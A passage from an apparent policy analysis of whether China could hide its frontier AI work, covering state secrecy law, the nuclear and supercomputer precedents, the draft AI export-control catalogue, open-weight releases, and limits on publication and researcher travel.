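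Secrecy could also spread into DeepSeek's commercial work. A document that summarizes, compiles or elaborates on a state secret must carry the same classification, and a company needs approval to transfer secret results even within China. If a researcher on the state project found a better way to train models, DeepSeek might be unable to use it in a public model. The company would have to either separate its state and commercial teams, which would duplicate some work, or get official approval for each idea it carried over.

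The models DeepSeek had already released would stay public. Its other work could continue, and a secret project would not necessarily stop it from selling shares. 中兵通信, a military supplier, trades its shares publicly and leaves classified information out of its annual report with the approval of the state defense industry regulator (*2024年度报告*, 2025). DeepSeek's investors might see that the company had government income without learning what the government had bought.

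### The nuclear program

China kept its nuclear weapons program far more secret than this. In January 1955 the leadership decided to build a bomb. It put the work under a ministry with a deliberately uninformative name, known from 1958 as the Second Ministry of Machine Building. The ministry's engineers enriched uranium at Lanzhou and built a reactor complex near Jiuquan, both in the northwestern province of Gansu. The weapon designers worked at Plant 221, on a high grassland in neighboring Qinghai, where officials had moved out the herding families and closed off more than 1,000 square kilometers. The test site was in the desert at Lop Nur, in Xinjiang.

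The scientists disappeared from public life. Wang Ganchang had helped discover a new subatomic particle at an international laboratory in the Soviet Union and was well known to foreign physicists. He joined the weapons program in 1961 and worked under the name Wang Jing for 17 years. Deng Jiaxian, who led the theoretical design of the bomb, told his wife in 1958 that he had a new job but could not say what or where it was. The Chinese press revealed his role only in 1986, a few weeks before he died.

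By 1962 China's nuclear weapons program involved so many ministries, institutes and factories that the leadership set up a commission to coordinate them. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired it, and the other 14 members were vice premiers and ministers. The commission could order organizations across the country to supply the program, according to John Lewis and Xue Litai's history *China Builds the Bomb* (1988). A mobilized AI program would probably need a similar commission, and its creation might be one of the few political signs that outsiders could notice.

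Even this program was partly visible to outsiders. American satellites photographed several of the sites, although analysts misjudged the purpose of some. China also announced its first test on the day it took place, 16 October 1964, because a bomb can only deter countries that know about it. A government with a powerful secret AI system might likewise reveal what the system could do but not how it worked.

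Frontier AI would be harder for China to hide than its nuclear weapons program was. The state already employed the physicists and owned the factories, and the program had no customers outside the government expecting new releases. Chinese AI researchers work for private companies in large cities, and many have published under their own names for years, so foreign analysts would notice if several hundred of them stopped publishing at once.

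### The missing supercomputers

A more recent case involved much less secrecy. The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year. Owners enter voluntarily by submitting their machine's speed on Linpack, a benchmark that involves solving a very large set of linear equations. Chinese machines held first place for most of the 2010s, and China publicized them.

The United States restricted sales to Chinese supercomputing centers in 2015, 2019 and 2021. China then kept its two newest large machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, off the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. In October 2021 the trade publication *The Next Platform* reported that both had passed one exaflop, or 10^18 calculations a second, and that OceanLight had reached 1.05 exaflops on the Linpack benchmark in March 2021. If that is right, OceanLight passed one exaflop more than a year before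 the American machine Frontier became the first on the list to do so, in June 2022.

Chinese scientists went on publishing research they had done on OceanLight. In November 2021 a team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in the field, for simulating a quantum circuit on 107,520 of its processors. Other papers described the processor, which has 384 computing cores. Each can perform 16 calculations per clock cycle at 2.25 billion cycles a second. From these figures, an outsider could work out the theoretical top speed:

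107,520 × 384 × 16 × 2.25 × 10^9 ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 calculations a second

A machine never reaches its top speed on Linpack. OceanLight's predecessor, Sunway TaihuLight, reached about 74 percent of its top speed. The same share would give OceanLight 1.1 exaflops, close to the figure *The Next Platform* reported. Tianhe-3 was harder to assess because its users published less, and estimates of its top speed ranged from about 1.3 to 2 exaflops.

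In one of the papers, a Chinese team reported in 2022 that it had trained a language model with 14.5 trillion parameters on 37 million of OceanLight's cores, and that the system could handle models with 174 trillion. The work demonstrated scale and did not produce a leading model, but it showed foreign readers that scientists were running large AI experiments on a machine missing from the ranking.

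Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's founders, believes the Chinese stopped submitting results to avoid provoking more US sanctions. This is an outsider's inference, but it fits the timing. If he is right, American pressure can make a Chinese program more secretive, and the secrecy law need not be involved. The owners stopped volunteering an official measurement, but the scientists still wanted to publish and win prizes, so outsiders could still estimate OceanLight's speed fairly well.

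### Why most frontier AI might stay open

The best argument against premise 2 is that China's frontier AI comes from companies that need customers and investors, and they attract both by showing people their models. Several also want foreign users. Classification would cut off much of the income that pays for their research. They would also lose the outside developers who find faults in their models and build products on them. A state that wanted the best possible AI would have good reason to leave most of this work unclassified.

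The state can pay for AI without making it secret, as it does at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, and officials are supposed to keep the number of secrets to a minimum under the 2025 classification rules. Even the military advertises some of what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes published requests for sensitive space, cyber and psychological warfare tools. CSET thinks the military is so explicit because it wants to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional defense industry.

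Bureaucratic rivalry is another obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the ministries, security services and military bodies that have a stake in Chinese AI policy, and finds that none of them has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. If no agency is in charge of judging which models are dangerous, it is unclear which would decide what to classify. The leadership overcame a similar problem in 1962, but it used a commission of its most senior officials to do so, and the work was on a weapon it had already decided it needed.

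These are strong reasons to doubt that China would classify its whole AI industry. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that it would run a small secret project, which would need only one or two good teams and a large computing cluster. The companies could still sell their other models, and that income would help keep researchers and engineers in the field.

### Whether China would copy American restrictions

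China might also tighten control because the United States did so first. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving foreigners access to Fable and Mythos, its strongest models. The order covered any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

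The order was itself partly secret, as the government had not published it when lawyers analyzed it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export control law because it applied to people who merely used a model. The order was short-lived, ending on 30 June according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), although Reuters reported a week later that only some trusted US organizations could use Mythos.

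The US government also made its own evaluations less open. According to the Asia Society, an executive order in June 2026 set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. That month, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its model evaluations, though it later published its assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI.

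Chinese officials were discussing limits of their own at about the same time. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, cites three people familiar with meetings between the government and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The participants discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. One of the three people said officials also talked about making it an offense under national security law to leak or steal proprietary AI technology. It was unclear whether or when any limits would take effect, and they might apply only to future models.

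Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said publicly that China needs a Mythos of its own. These fears could make officials want to hide a Chinese equivalent from the United States, the country it would be meant to deter, and try to stop American companies from learning from Chinese methods.

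The evidence that China was copying the June order is weaker. In April, China's state planning agency told Meta to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus. In May, Chinese legal experts proposed that the most sensitive frontier models be kept off the public market or offered only in China. The order may have strengthened the case for controls, but it cannot have started the discussion. The Commerce Ministry, which oversees exports, led the meetings with the companies. If officials had been planning to move AI into classified laboratories, they would more likely have given that job to the military or the secrecy authorities.

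### Three cases

Chinese secrecy could take at least three forms, and outsiders would lose different things in each:

- **Full classification.** The state classifies the frontier work of all the leading laboratories, including their people, computing clusters and results. Voluntary disclosure stops, and outsiders have to rely on independent observation and old models. The nuclear program is the closest precedent.
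- **A secret core.** The state classifies one or a few projects and gives them some of the best researchers and chips, while companies go on releasing other models, which show only a minimum of what China can do. The supercomputers are a partial precedent, although their users published far more than staff on a classified project could.
- **Export control alone.** The state restricts foreign access to the strongest models without making them state secrets. Companies still sell them to Chinese customers, so millions of people know roughly what they can do. Foreign laboratories lose the weights and legal access to the online service, but they can still read papers, reviews and test results that appear in China. The talks that Reuters described point toward this case.

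## Whether open-weight releases would end

If officials classified a model, its developer could not publish the weights. Premise 3 of the going-dark argument is the broader claim that classification would end all open-weight releases. Whether that is true depends on how many models officials would classify, which depends on what China gains and risks by giving weights away.

### What China gains from publishing weights

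Open releases help companies that are short of chips. A company that offers a model online needs computing power for every question a customer asks, whereas a user who downloads the weights supplies the chips. Webster points out that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve their users while training the next model. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that outside developers also improve a published model at no cost to the company. They put 2025 AI investment at $350 billion or more for the four largest American technology companies and under $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

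Chinese chipmakers also benefit from open-weight releases. Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so Huawei and its Chinese rivals have to build an alternative and tune it on real models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, all of these chipmakers can start tuning their software on it. In the leaked minutes of DeepSeek's investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng said that Chinese products were quickly eroding CUDA's advantage, although it still took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

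Free models win users abroad. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Singapore's national AI program built a model on Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept Chinese technical standards too. An article in Lawfare compares the weights to the subsidized equipment Chinese telecom companies used to enter poorer countries, because in both cases the first part is almost free but useless without the technology around it. Developers have dozens of language models to choose from, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes, so a company that stopped publishing its weights might lose many of its users.

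Some foreign customers will use a Chinese model only if they can run it themselves. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in an interview that Americans "just don't accept your API" (the connection through which a customer's software uses an online model). Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open releases after DeepSeek's success with R1.

Finally, Chinese government offices, banks and military units can run downloaded models offline and retrain them on classified data. If they relied on a foreign online service, their data would leave the country and the provider could cut them off. A closed Chinese service would keep the data at home, but the provider could still cut them off.

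China could keep some of these benefits without publishing anything. A ministry could order a company to hand its weights privately to the military and to Huawei, which would preserve offline use and much of the help to chipmakers. Private transfers would not bring in foreign users or unpaid foreign developers. Secrecy would therefore hurt China mainly in commerce and diplomacy, and leaders who thought AGI would be decisive might accept that.

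American policy could also make openness less valuable. Cheung and Wang write that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights, and that Chinese legal scholars see this as an advantage. But by July 2026 people in Washington were discussing bans on open-weight models based on country of origin. Under a ban, Chinese companies would lose users in a rich market, and Beijing would have one less reason to tolerate the risks.

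### The reasons to stop

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them after release. Gu Lingyun, a scholar at Peking University, has warned that once people modify the files and pass them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can tell where they went. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) adds that officials lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, so they will sometimes approve a dangerous model. People anywhere could then adapt it for cyberattacks or biological design.

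Huang Li, a Chinese researcher with state funding, wants a list of models that companies may not open-source. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. Read strictly, the rule on computer flaws would already cover Kimi K3, which completed a simulated attack on a company network.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because hardly anyone has the computers to run them at a dangerous scale, and the one actor that does, the United States, already has stronger models. The size of the files partly supports this. At one byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least 35 of them, which would cost $1.4 million at $40,000 each. But an attacker could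 rent 35 chips for $70 an hour, at the $2 per chip that DeepSeek assumed for a similar model of chip. A criminal group could easily afford that, and so could a foreign intelligence service.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop releases. People in China have to identify themselves to get online, the police watch the main platforms, and the models carry some political censorship. Webster considers a threat to Chinese computer systems a much more plausible trigger. Since the government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster infers that officials did not find the risk unacceptable. That assumes they had examined the models closely. In October the Commerce Ministry began requiring companies to register exports, partly to learn what they planned to export, so it may not have known enough about the models to judge the risk.

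### From the court roundtable to Kimi K3

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, proposed treating technology in three tiers:

- **Basic and general-purpose technology:** developers file a notice with the regulator.
- **Strategic and frontier technology:** developers face export controls and must pass a security assessment.
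- **Core technology that bears on national security:** developers in principle do not open-source it, or do so only in a limited and strictly controlled way.

An official court journal published a summary, which gave the idea some standing but no legal force. The top tier also wouldn't require state secrecy, since a company could keep a model's weights private and still sell access to it in China.

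On 7 July, Reuters reported talks between the Commerce Ministry and leading AI companies. According to The Straits Times, officials from the state planning agency also attended and raised the possibility of restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. The talks also covered unreleased models. The Wire China lists a ban on public release among the options discussed at these meetings, but in Reuters' account that idea came from a roundtable in May. The sources at the talks described only limits on overseas access.

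Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 nine days later, on 16 July. Within a day it became the first Chinese model to lead a popular ranking of how well models build web interfaces, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed companies to publish the weights of such a capable model.

On 17 July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision in favor of open weights, but Webster concludes that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not settled how to combine them. Webster notes that Xi's next point was about risk and keeping AI "controllable", and that he ended the speech by calling for better safeguards against losing control of it. The phrase about open source also goes back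 to a Chinese plan from 2017, before large language models existed.

Moonshot uploaded K3's full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. By then the ministry had known about the model for at least eleven days and had been discussing limits on models like it. It either chose not to intervene or was not ready to.

### Announcement No. 48

Three months later, on 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued their first detailed written proposal. Announcement No. 48 is a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. The catalogue is older than the AI race, and CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates a version to which China had just added battery manufacturing. The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern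 AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries invited comments until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

The draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model met any one of three tests, as Rong (荣) (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP of compute.
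- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities rank in the top ten in the world.

Each test would cover different models. The compute limit is nearly seven times Luong's estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, so it would cover few Chinese models at first. The parameter limit would cover more, because Chinese laboratories build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each piece of text. The ranking would change with every major release. If ten American models ranked above every Chinese one, the ranking test would cover no Chinese models at first, but would begin to cover them as China caught up. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a detailed explanation by the state broadcaster's commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), does not identify the ranking that officials would use.

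Companies could not export a model of any size trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and would need a license for one trained on the less sensitive "important data". The draft also covers agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. A capable agent would normally need an export license, but one built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work could not leave China. Ordinary trade law would therefore keep the military's own systems in China, even if nobody had classified them.

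Under the Commerce Ministry's explanation, published by Xinhua, restricted technology counts as an export when it moves from inside China to outside. The controls therefore cover installing a restricted model on servers abroad, but not using one through a website, an app or an API, because the foreign user receives only the model's answers. The ministry would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. For new open-source releases, it promises automatic licenses, so that companies could in most cases export as soon as they filed.

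None of these licenses will exist until the final catalogue takes effect. For now, companies must register on a ministry website before exporting anything on the draft list. The ministry told reporters it wanted to understand demand for these exports and guard against possible risks. Registration now gives Chinese officials, but not foreign analysts, advance notice of important releases.

### The tests applied to Kimi K3

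Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 percent more than the size limit, and that alone would make its core technology restricted.

It is less clear whether K3 meets the compute test. Suppose, for illustration, that Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × N × D, the model would have to use about 560 billion parameters at a time to reach 10^26 FLOP:

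10^26 / (6 × 3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.6 × 10^11

That would be a fifth of the model. DeepSeek's V3 used about a twentieth of its parameters at a time. If K3 used a similar share, its training compute would be well below the limit. K3 might also rank in the top ten, depending on which ranking officials chose.

The draft would still exempt K3's weights because Moonshot published them in July. Rong reaches the same conclusion about K3 and the open versions of Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten, and its weights are public too. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is above the size limit and closed, so it would get no exemption.

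The more important case is a new model of K3's size, trained on ordinary data. Its treatment would depend on what the company did with it:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it online to foreign users | No license needed |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic license |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic license in lower-risk cases |
| Installs the unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary license, which officials could refuse |

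If the rules had applied in July, Moonshot could have launched K3 online on the 16th without permission, but it would have needed an automatic license for the upload on the 27th. The exemption for public technology would cover what Moonshot had published, but probably not any listed training methods it had kept private.

The case of Manus, an AI company, helps explain why a company could give a model to the whole world more easily than to one foreign customer. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials blocked the sale in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. Rong thinks the case did much to bring about the new controls. If so, officials were mainly worried about private sales of Chinese technology, and open weights were a lesser concern.

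### The first registrations and the dispute over automatic approval

About a week after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could go ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax confirmed this to the Hong Kong stock exchange. Its filing covered several models it had recently released or expected to release, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). DeepSeek is not listed on an exchange, and Yuyuan Tantian did not identify the DeepSeek models involved. EconoTimes reported in *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also available to download by 22 October.

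Some in the industry welcomed the new procedure. The founder of a start-up that sells AI abroad told the STAR Market Daily that companies had held back because they had to guess where the legal limits lay, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). An analyst at a brokerage expected foreign customers to trust Chinese models more. Both had a commercial interest in reassuring foreign buyers. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a similar promise from the state media account that companies can carry on their business "as usual".

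These registrations are limited evidence of how the final rules will work. The companies told the ministry about their exports, but nobody has yet applied for a license under the new catalogue, so officials have had no chance to refuse one. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that DeepSeek's models were already in use around the world. A better test would be whether officials let a company publish a new model with unusually strong hacking capabilities.

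Vivek Chilukuri, of the Center for a New American Security, saw the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights, while the ministry presents it as support for open source. Which description fits better depends on how much discretion officials would have. If they had to license every properly filed open release, the system would amount to a notice requirement, like the lowest tier of Chen's proposal, but if they could delay or reject filings, it would be closer to the middle tier's security review.

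The ministry has good grounds for its position. It consulted the leading companies before publishing the draft, and two lawyers involved told Yuyuan Tantian that it adopted many of their suggestions. It has also said explicitly that new open releases will get automatic licenses, and 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported the same. But the same lawyers were still waiting for clearer instructions on how to apply. Yuyuan Tantian also describes the system as a way to find and cut off technology transfers that endanger national security, which would require some power to refuse licenses.

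The draft leaves a bigger gap on hacking skills. It would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI technology for finding software flaws. Many general-purpose models can do some of both, and the ministry has not explained whether the rules would cover them or only tools built for those purposes. On the broader reading, officials could block the strongest open models without amending the catalogue. Automatic licensing would not help, because a company cannot get a license for a prohibited export.

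There was no sign of a final catalogue by early December 2026. Until one takes effect, companies only have to register, and the promised automatic approval is not yet in force.

### What each kind of secrecy would do to releases

Under full classification, the leading laboratories would stop publishing new frontier models. Smaller Chinese companies might continue, and foreigners would keep every model they had already downloaded, but two years later an analyst could learn almost nothing from those models about the best Chinese ones. Still, if DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all stopped releasing models within a few months of each other, foreign governments would know that something had changed, even if they could not tell what.

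If only the core of the program were secret, open-weight releases could go on much as before. A company might publish ordinary models, or older versions of its best ones, while a vetted team worked on a stronger model. A steady flow of good open models would falsely reassure outsiders that China had nothing to hide.

Analysts might not notice if a company gradually held its models back for longer. Suppose it usually publishes a model one month after finishing it, and over two years the delay grows to seven months. The models it finishes in those 24 months then come out over 30 months, so progress seems to run at 24/30, or 80 percent, of its true speed. An analyst could easily blame the slowdown on a shortage of chips. If the delay then stayed at seven months, the apparent speed would return to normal, but every public model would be six months further behind the company's best work than before.

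Export control alone could have very different effects depending on its form. Under Announcement No. 48 as drafted, most open releases would continue, and foreigners could still use closed models online. Under the top tier of Chen's proposal, companies would keep the weights of the most sensitive models private, so foreign testers could test them only online, if Beijing allowed it. The limits officials discussed with companies in the summer might have ended online access too.

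Premise 3 therefore holds if the whole program is classified, but is mostly wrong if only a core is secret. The draft catalogue is also some evidence against it, because officials who were worried about national security still chose to make open release easy. But they made that choice when China had no mobilized program and no American crash program to respond to, and either could change their decision.

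### Companies that close models for profit

Companies can also stop publishing weights for purely commercial reasons. A company that publishes its weights has to compete for paying customers with every other business that runs the same model. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed. Alibaba published most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen3-Max only as an online service. In January 2026 Chinese media described an argument inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about income from the online service. Cheung and Wang think the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba's cloud technology chief.

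DeepSeek's new policy of approving online service and weights separately also makes it easier to keep a profitable model closed. The chip shortage now encourages companies to release weights, because they cannot serve everyone who wants their models. As they get more chips, they can sell more access themselves and will have less reason to let others run the models for free. Chinese AI could therefore become less open as it becomes stronger, even without a government decision.

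If a Chinese company stopped publishing weights, analysts should first check whether it was still selling the model. A company that closes a model for profit advertises it and sets a price, and foreigners can usually test it online, whereas a classified model would have no public price or users. The commercial explanation would be much weaker if several companies with different business models stopped publishing at about the same time and none offered a new model for sale, even inside China.

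## Whether publication and contact abroad would end

Premise 3 of the going-dark argument also covers publication and foreign contact. Chinese laboratories publish much of what they learn about building models, and some of their researchers still meet foreigners. Classification would largely end both for anyone on a secret project. The effect on other researchers is less clear, because China can limit papers and travel without classifying anything.

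### What Chinese laboratories publish

Papers explain how a laboratory trains its models, which outsiders can't work out from weights. A good example is group relative policy optimization, a training method that DeepSeek described in its DeepSeekMath paper in February 2024 and later used for R1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and software scores each one. The method then compares each score, r, with the rest of the group:

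advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. DeepSeek's method saves memory and computing power because it doesn't need a second large model to estimate how well the first should do, as the usual alternative did. Laboratories in many countries now use it.

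Some Chinese companies also submit their work to outside reviewers. *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025 after eight specialists reviewed it, and printed their reports alongside DeepSeek's replies. DeepSeek added details about its safety tests and training data, and denied that it had deliberately copied reasoning from OpenAI's models. Two months later, a team led by Alibaba's Qwen researchers won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The team compared more than 30 variants of one part of a language model and published results that companies usually keep to themselves, including those for variants that helped little.

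Chinese companies publish less about safety. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory produces much of the most detailed work. In July 2025 it tested models for seven kinds of risk, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and reported that none had crossed its red lines. The same month the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave DeepSeek and Z.ai an F in its safety index, the lowest grade among seven companies. The institute acknowledged that its index rewards voluntary disclosure, which is less customary in China. Company leaders have since begun to talk more about safety. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both recently discussed AGI and safety evaluation in public.

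Researchers have their own reasons to publish. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company lost nothing by publishing, and that engineers feel a sense of achievement when others build on their work. A publication record also helps a researcher find another job. A ministry could pay cleared researchers well, and China's secrecy rules protect their promotions, but the ministry could not give them an international reputation.

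This adds to the drawbacks of secrecy but wouldn't prevent it. Many leading American researchers work for companies that publish little about their best models. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

### Review before publication and closed databases

China has already controlled what scientists could publish on a sensitive subject without formally making the whole subject a state secret. In April 2020 CNN found notices on the websites of two Chinese universities with rules for publishing research into the origin of the coronavirus. Under these rules, researchers needed approval from their university and then from a central government task force before sending a paper to a journal. The universities soon deleted the notices.

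Chinese scientists kept publishing about the COVID-19 virus, but some important evidence came out very late. Government scientists sampled the Huanan market in Wuhan in early 2020, and their full analysis appeared in *Nature* only in April 2023. If AI papers also needed central approval, similar delays would damage foreign estimates of Chinese AI more than they damaged virology, because a paper on training methods can be out of date within a year. Many Chinese universities already ask authors to confirm that a paper contains no state secrets, but no public rule requires central approval for AI papers in general.

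In March 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, told foreign universities that it would suspend their access to dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks from 1 April. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that May that Beijing was limiting foreign access to several kinds of data, partly because American think tanks, including CSET, had used open Chinese sources to study sensitive subjects such as military technology.

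The CNKI restrictions did little to hide frontier AI, because the leading companies publish in English on foreign websites and at foreign conferences. They mattered more for defense research, where a student's thesis might name a supervisor, a laboratory and a funding program. Even there, outsiders lost only some of the information, since CSET could still study the contract awards the military published.

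### Travel controls

Chinese officials have tightened control over AI researchers' travel in stages. In March 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were warning AI leaders to avoid the United States. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, officials feared that travelers might reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, or that the United States might detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations. The warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. There was no official ban, but the *Journal* reported that those who went anyway were supposed to declare their plans in advance and tell the authorities afterward whom they had met.

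In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China had extended its exit controls to leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, who now needed approval before going abroad. The controls already covered nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state companies, according to Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (2026), a Taiwanese account of Bloomberg's reporting.

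The State Council then put part of this into published law. Its new exit and entry rules, released in July, took effect on 15 September 2026. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report, describes the main provisions:

- Officials can stop people from leaving China if they consider them a danger to the country's "industrial or technological security".
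- They can do the same to people who break the rules on importing and exporting technology.
- They can bar anyone who commits illegal acts abroad from leaving again for between six months and three years after returning.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the authorities can define these grounds vaguely and adjust them easily, so outsiders will understand the rules only when they see cases. For example, if Announcement No. 48, the draft catalogue of controlled technologies, takes effect, a researcher who explains an unpublished training method to a foreign laboratory might be exporting controlled technology without a license. Officials could then use the exit rules against that person.

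Two weeks after the rules took effect, Newtalk relayed another Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. According to the report, officials had begun telling some founders and heads of AI and chip companies that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel, even for a short holiday. The sources described this as a review, not a blanket ban, and expected it to cover more people over time. Chinese officials have not publicly confirmed the details.

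The evidence for these measures is uneven. The State Council rules, which allow outright bans on particular people, are public. The evidence for the approval system for AI staff and their families comes from anonymous reports. That system lets officials decide each trip separately, so they could allow a researcher to attend a safety conference in Singapore and refuse the same person a visit to a laboratory in California. The foreign host would know only that the guest had not come. Some researchers would probably stop asking for permission to travel.

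All of this happened without any publicly known mobilization. China can therefore keep company researchers at home while their work remains unclassified, so a drop in travel is only weak evidence of a secret program.

### What people learn from meetings

Foreigners can learn some things in Track II and Track 1.5 talks that they would struggle to get from papers, such as what the other side means by its terms. For example, the White House text of the AI agreement that Trump and Xi reached in September 2026 refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" and the Chinese text to "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. Trump uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, but a Chinese official who did not know this could think that Washington wanted to discuss only hypothetical future machines.

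Participants can also find out who makes decisions. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap," in which companies and universities know most about frontier AI but governments make the policy. A foreigner can't learn from an organization chart which experts a minister listens to, but may learn it from the other side's specialists after several years of meetings.

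A third benefit is early warning of official positions. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects what Chinese scholars published around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xiao proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted incident reporting and crisis communication. Four months later, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. Cai also wrote that China would not accept risk assessment or technology reviews under rules that the United States alone had defined.

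These experts are an imperfect guide to government policy, because they also proposed several things that the governments have not publicly adopted, including joint exercises and wider talks with other nuclear powers. They published these ideas, so a foreigner could read them without attending a meeting. At a meeting, though, a participant can ask which proposals have support inside the government.

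Meetings provide much less information about what Chinese models can do, partly by design. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) examines how such talks could reveal capabilities that a government wants to keep secret. A participant might disclose them deliberately to build trust, or inadvertently while discussing where companies are investing. The paper recommends less risky subjects, such as testing procedures, regulation and red lines that no developer should cross. If participants follow this advice, ending the talks would deprive foreign governments of little direct knowledge of Chinese capabilities. They would lose more of their understanding of Chinese intentions and decision-making.

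### The main unofficial talks

The best-established channel on AI and national security is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Xiao's center at Tsinghua. It began in October 2019. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) reports twelve rounds of talks with nearly 40 experts. Two private foundations pay for it, so neither government can end it by cutting its funding.

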